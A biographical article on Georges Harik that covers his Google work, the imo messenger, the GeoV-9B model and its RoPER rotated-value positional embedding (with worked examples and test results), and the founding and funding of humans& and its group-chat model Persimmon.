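According to the SEO by the Sea profile, Harik also had a part in the first product plan for AdWords Online. AdWords advertisers bid on keywords that bring up their advertisements next to search results. Dean testified that "Online" at Google meant self-service, so AdWords Online was presumably the version that advertisers could use without a salesperson.

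In 1999, Dean and two other engineers spent about two months designing and writing Google's first system for placing advertisements on search pages. Google's lawyers showed the court weekly notes by its engineers from August 23 of that year, with Harik's name on them. The notes are good evidence that he was working at Google by then, but they don't connect him with the advertising system.

The Google Search Appliance was a machine that organisations could buy to search their own documents. The profile also describes Harik as a co-developer of its technology, but doesn't specify which part he worked on.

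His patents show more clearly which areas he worked in. The earliest cover finding related web pages from the links between them, using editorial opinion to rank search results, and large-scale machine learning. The later patents listed in Patent Leaderboard, a database of inventors, include methods for choosing where advertisements may appear and one for compressing data. The database lists 82 patents, but these are not all separate inventions. The 2014 PHIL patent continues an earlier one, and two of the advertising patents have the same title.

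### Directing the Googlettes

As director of Googlettes, Harik was responsible for a group of new products. According to the profile, the Googlettes teams worked on Gmail, Google Talk, Google Video, Picasa, Orkut, Google Groups and Google Mobile under him. Unlike real start-ups, they got their money, computers and first users from Google.

Buchheit began Gmail alone in late 2001, while still finishing his work on Google Groups, and Sanjeev Singh and Jing Lim then joined him. It is unclear whether Gmail was already a Googlette at that point or came under Harik later.

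Mayer, a product manager, wanted Gmail to have a free basic version and a paid upgrade. She thought people would ignore untargeted advertisements and find targeted ones creepy. Buchheit wanted the whole service to be free and to carry advertisements. He added them to the prototype overnight and went home to sleep. When Mayer saw them the next morning, she wanted them removed, but she waited for him to come back and in the meantime found some of them useful. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, liked them too.

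By Mayer's account, an engineer settled one of Gmail's most important questions by building something its product manager had argued against. A director above them could determine whether a product survived by finding people for its team, setting its priorities or cancelling it, but that is different from having the idea or writing the code. The distinction is even clearer for some of the other products. Picasa was a photo program made by a company that Google bought in 2004, and the social network Orkut was named after the engineer who created it, Orkut Büyükkökten.

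## After Google: imo, angel investing, an open language model and humans&amp;

Harik co-founded his next company, PageBites, with his brother Ralph. It began with search engines that each covered one kind of information, then moved into messaging with imo. Some sources date imo to 2005 and others to 2007, perhaps because the company started in 2005 and the messaging service in 2007.

In those years people often had friends on several messaging services, such as AOL's AIM and Yahoo's, that did not connect to each other. imo connected its users to these services, so that one free program could hold all their conversations. Time named imo one of the 50 best websites of 2012.

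### Why imo dropped the other networks

In early 2014 imo emailed its users that it would soon stop connecting to AIM, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and every other outside service, and gave them a few days to download their chat logs. It would offer only its own network, which it had run since early 2012, and concentrate on video and audio calls. Time's columnist, a devoted user, assumed that imo needed the money. Harik said imo wasn't trying to make a profit yet: "we don't have a business model."

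His explanation was partly financial, though. imo thought it might need about ten times as many users to succeed financially one day, and Harik doubted, for several reasons, that third-party networks could bring that growth.

The owner of a network could block imo at any time. Skype did so in May 2013, without warning, and imo's users blamed imo. Other networks allowed imo to connect but didn't give it every feature. imo could not update a user's status on Google Hangouts, the successor to Google Talk, which Harik had overseen, so people who were online appeared offline. Facebook failed to deliver some messages from outside programs.

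Newer mobile services, such as WhatsApp, Viber and Line, did not let outside programs connect at all. Harik called WhatsApp "belligerent" about it. As people moved to these apps, a program that joined the older networks would cover fewer and fewer of their conversations. imo's engineers concluded that supporting third-party networks was hopeless in the long run.

This is a good argument against relying on other companies' networks, but it doesn't show that imo's own network would do better. A messaging network is only useful to people whose friends are on it. imo had avoided that problem by connecting to networks that already had many users. Now it had to compete with WhatsApp directly, and many of its users had come for the feature it was removing. One advantage was that its video calls worked in a web browser without extra software, which Harik said its bigger rivals lacked. The columnist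 interviewed him over imo's video service on an iPad and found the quality excellent, but still looked for another program that joined several networks.

Later events support Harik's forecast about the old networks. AOL closed AIM in 2017 and Yahoo closed its messenger in 2018, so imo would have lost both anyway. imo's own network did attract users, and in 2019 the Chinese live-streaming company YY, now called JOYY, reported more than 200 million monthly users for imo. imo has become one of JOYY's products.

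Harik's angel investments are harder to trace. Very young companies rarely publish their ownership stakes, and investor directories are poor evidence of how much anyone invested. Company and press statements confirm one large AI investment, in his own company, humans&.

### GeoV and the problem of position

Before humans&, Harik went back to building models himself. He designed GeoV-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, lists Harik personally as the developer. It is unclear whether or how his laboratory, HS Labs, was involved.

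GeoV is unusual in how it handles the positions of words. It is a Transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and uses a step called attention to pass information between them. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to get a weight for each, then passes on the weighted average of their values.

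This calculation does not depend on word order. A popular remedy is rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the program compares a query with a key, only the difference between the two angles matters. The weights therefore reflect how far apart two tokens are, but the values do not, because RoPE does not rotate them.

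In 2022, Harik and Jayasiri, in *Rotary Positional Embeddings with Relative distances (RoPER)*, proposed rotating the values as well. For a token at position i, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the attention weights as RoPE does.
2. Rotate the value of each token j by the angle jθ, where θ is the angle for one position.
3. Take the weighted average of the rotated values.
4. Rotate the result backwards by iθ.

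If a is the attention weight, v the value and R(φ) a rotation by the angle φ, the result is

R(−iθ) × Σ a(i, j) R(jθ) v(j) = Σ a(i, j) R((j − i)θ) v(j)

The two sides are equal because rotating a sum is the same as rotating each of its terms, and the angles of successive rotations add up. The absolute positions i and j cancel out, leaving only the distance between them. The method also takes little computation. The program rotates every token's value once before the averaging and every result once after it, so it doesn't need a separate rotation for each pair of a token with itself or an earlier one. A text of 2,048 tokens has about 2.1 million such pairs.

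The phrases "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which PHIL could not tell apart, show what RoPER adds. Suppose the value of "dog" is the point (1, 0), the value of "man" is (0, 1), and θ is 30°. A fourth token follows the phrase and splits its attention equally between "dog" and "man". In "dog bites man", "dog" is three positions back, so its value is rotated by −90°, and "man" is one position back, so its value is rotated by −30°.

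| Phrase | Rotated value of "dog" | Rotated value of "man" | Average with RoPE | Average with RoPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | (0, −1) | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.25, −0.07) |
| man bites dog | (0.87, −0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.93, −0.25) |

RoPE alone gives the fourth token the same numbers in both cases, while RoPER gives it different numbers in each. The RoPER numbers stay the same if the whole phrase moves elsewhere in the text.

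The example exaggerates the problem. RoPE would usually give the two words different weights, and Harik and Jayasiri point to research in which Transformers learned positions without explicit help. A real model has many pairs of numbers that rotate at different speeds, since a single pair with a 30° step would return to its starting angle after twelve positions. A walkthrough of the code, *Rotary Positional Embeddings with Relative distance (RoPER)*, credits the method to Harik and builds on his original program. By default, the code rotates only half of each value, so the other half passes on the word's content unchanged.

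### Tests of RoPER

Harik and Jayasiri compared RoPER with RoPE on three artificial tasks in which distance matters. In the first, small models with 20 million parameters had to add numbers of up to eight digits and write out every step, including the carried digits. In the second, they had to copy a string from a given index to its end, so for "dyjeofuxvejmg" and the index 8 the answer is "vejmg". In the third, an even smaller model had to find an earlier occurrence of some letters and continue from there. The text used only four letters, which makes misleading matches common.

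RoPER did better on these tasks. Harik and Jayasiri trained each kind of model ten times, which is more careful than a single comparison, but they dropped the worst run of each before averaging. That could inflate the average of whichever method fails more often. They also scored the first two tasks on 128 problems per run, few enough for chance to move a single run's accuracy by several percentage points.

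Harik and Jayasiri found no benefit from RoPER on ordinary text. Two models with 200 million parameters, one using RoPE and the other RoPER, reached similar losses when trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers concluded only that RoPER does no harm there.

Other researchers have since arrived at the same operation. *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (2023) rotates values to record the relative timing of signals from neurons, which improved the model in early experiments. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) lists further independent versions in computer vision and robotics, and one in DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model. DeepSeek's engineers saved memory by using the same stored numbers as both keys and values. Rotating the keys therefore rotates the values too, so the model has to rotate the result back, as in Harik's fourth step.

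García-Castellanos and colleagues do not cite Harik and Jayasiri. They write that nobody had studied the method on its own in standard language models, which overlooks the 2022 experiments. Nothing suggests that any of these groups took the idea from Harik, so he has a good claim to an early version of it but not to influencing the later ones.

However, their test is much more informative than his. They trained models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, changing only whether the values rotate. The figures below are perplexities for the larger model. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Both versions use YaRN, which adjusts the rotation speeds to help a model handle texts longer than those it was trained on.

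| Length of text, in tokens | RoPE | Rotated values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (the length used in training) | 15.64 | 15.52 |
| 2,048 | 16.05 | 15.78 |
| 4,096 | 48.61 | 18.40 |
| 8,192 | 154.61 | 35.95 |
| 16,384 | 270.98 | 124.82 |

At the training length the gain is less than 1%, which would be nearly invisible on a chart of losses. This fits Harik and Jayasiri's finding of no clear difference on Wikipedia. The large gains come on longer texts, which they did not test in their language-model experiment. The method also helped models find and combine facts scattered through a long text, a task closer to Harik's artificial ones.

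García-Castellanos and colleagues do not know exactly why the gap is so large on long texts. They guess that unfamiliar distances distort RoPE's weights but not its values, so the two no longer match, whereas with RoPER both change in the same way. The better model still performs poorly at 16,384 tokens, and both models are tiny by current standards.

### How good GeoV was

The first files for GeoV-9B date from about spring 2023. Harik and Jayasiri planned to train it on 300 billion tokens of English web text and Wikipedia, and to publish new weights every 20 billion tokens. They made every digit and symbol a separate token to improve the model's mathematics and code. They also wanted to train smaller and larger versions to make models broadly available.

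They trained the model twice. The same text could appear more than once in the first run, but only once in the second, GeoV-9B-r2. Harik published scores from about 80 billion tokens into each run.

| Test | Score from guessing | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25% | 63.1% | 61.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 50% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
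| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 50% | 59.4% | 58.7% |
| MathQA (mathematical word problems) | 20% | 23.7% | 23.5% |

GeoV had learned a fair amount about ordinary language but almost no mathematics. Splitting numbers into digits could not make up for having little mathematics in the training data. Avoiding repeated text hadn't helped either, at least by this stage of training. Meta had trained its 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, released in February 2023, on a trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GeoV.

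These scores can't show whether RoPER works, because Harik did not train a matching 9-billion-parameter model with plain RoPE. GeoV's model pages list no results past 81 billion tokens, so the project may have stopped well short of its target.

### The founding and financing of humans&

humans& began in September 2025 with five co-founders, according to Particle.news' *Humans&amp; Lands $480 Million Seed at $4.48 Billion Valuation*. Besides Harik they were Andi Peng, who had helped train Anthropic's Claude models, Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, who had worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, and Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor who studies how people reason and communicate. Zelikman is the chief executive.

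The company's investors describe its founding differently. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Announcing our investment in humans&amp;*, names only Zelikman and Harik as founders. His firm, Scale Venture Partners, invested in October 2025, before the company had an office, so he was in a good position to know who started it. The firm's page on the company, *Humans&amp;*, lists all five on the team. Forerunner Ventures' *humans&amp;* names Zelikman, Goodman and Peng but not Harik or He, and is probably incomplete. Most likely, Zelikman and Harik began the project and the others joined very early.

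Harik and SV Angel led the $480 million seed round, which valued humans&amp; at $4.48 billion. The other investors included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, Google's venture arm GV and Emerson Collective, according to *Humans&amp; Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026). A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and puts in a large share of the money, but the amount Harik invested is not public. The investors bought about a tenth of the company, 10.7% if the valuation includes the new money and 9.7% if it doesn't.

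The law firm Goodwin, which advised humans& on the deal, puts the total at over $500 million and the valuation at about $4.5 billion. More investors may have joined after the January announcement. Either way, the sum was unusually large for a company with no commercial product and, by SiliconANGLE's count, an initial team of about 20 people.

The investors were funding a plan to train models that pursue long-term goals with people by asking what they mean, proposing plans, negotiating trade-offs and remembering earlier discussions. Scale Venture Partners contrasts this with training a model to complete a task in a single exchange. humans& presents its approach as a way to strengthen human teamwork.

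humans& released its first model, Persimmon, on September 10, 2026, according to the jobs site Simplify. Persimmon simulates group chats, whereas most assistants talk to one person at a time. The company tests it with a multi-user version of the Turing test, which checks whether people can tell the model from a human, and with a "Trickle Test" that concerns the pace of human conversation. humans& has also released an open-source tool for copying updated weights between the machines that train a model and those that run it.

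Persimmon scored 60.7% for coherence over conversations of 80 turns, against 98.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Real group chats wander too, so a model that imitates them doesn't need to match an assistant's score. But a tool for long projects has to keep track of what people have agreed. Simplify also reports concerns about impersonation, privacy and manipulation. A model that writes convincingly like several people at once could make a false consensus look real.

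### What Harik has said about AI

Harik has said little in public about what AI should do. Speaking to the New York Times about the funding round, he said, "A lot of our investors are human, and they care where humanity is going." He has also said that "no one really accomplishes anything alone" and that it is mostly teams of people who build amazing things. These remarks support the company's focus on collaboration, but in them he doesn't explain how a model that makes teams more productive would avoid replacing some of their members.

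Empowering workers instead of replacing them is the company's aim, and Harik's own quoted words are less specific. He does not appear to have taken a position on how dangerous advanced AI might become or how governments should regulate it. The plan to make GeoV's models broadly available suggests that in 2023 he favoured open release, at least for models of that size.
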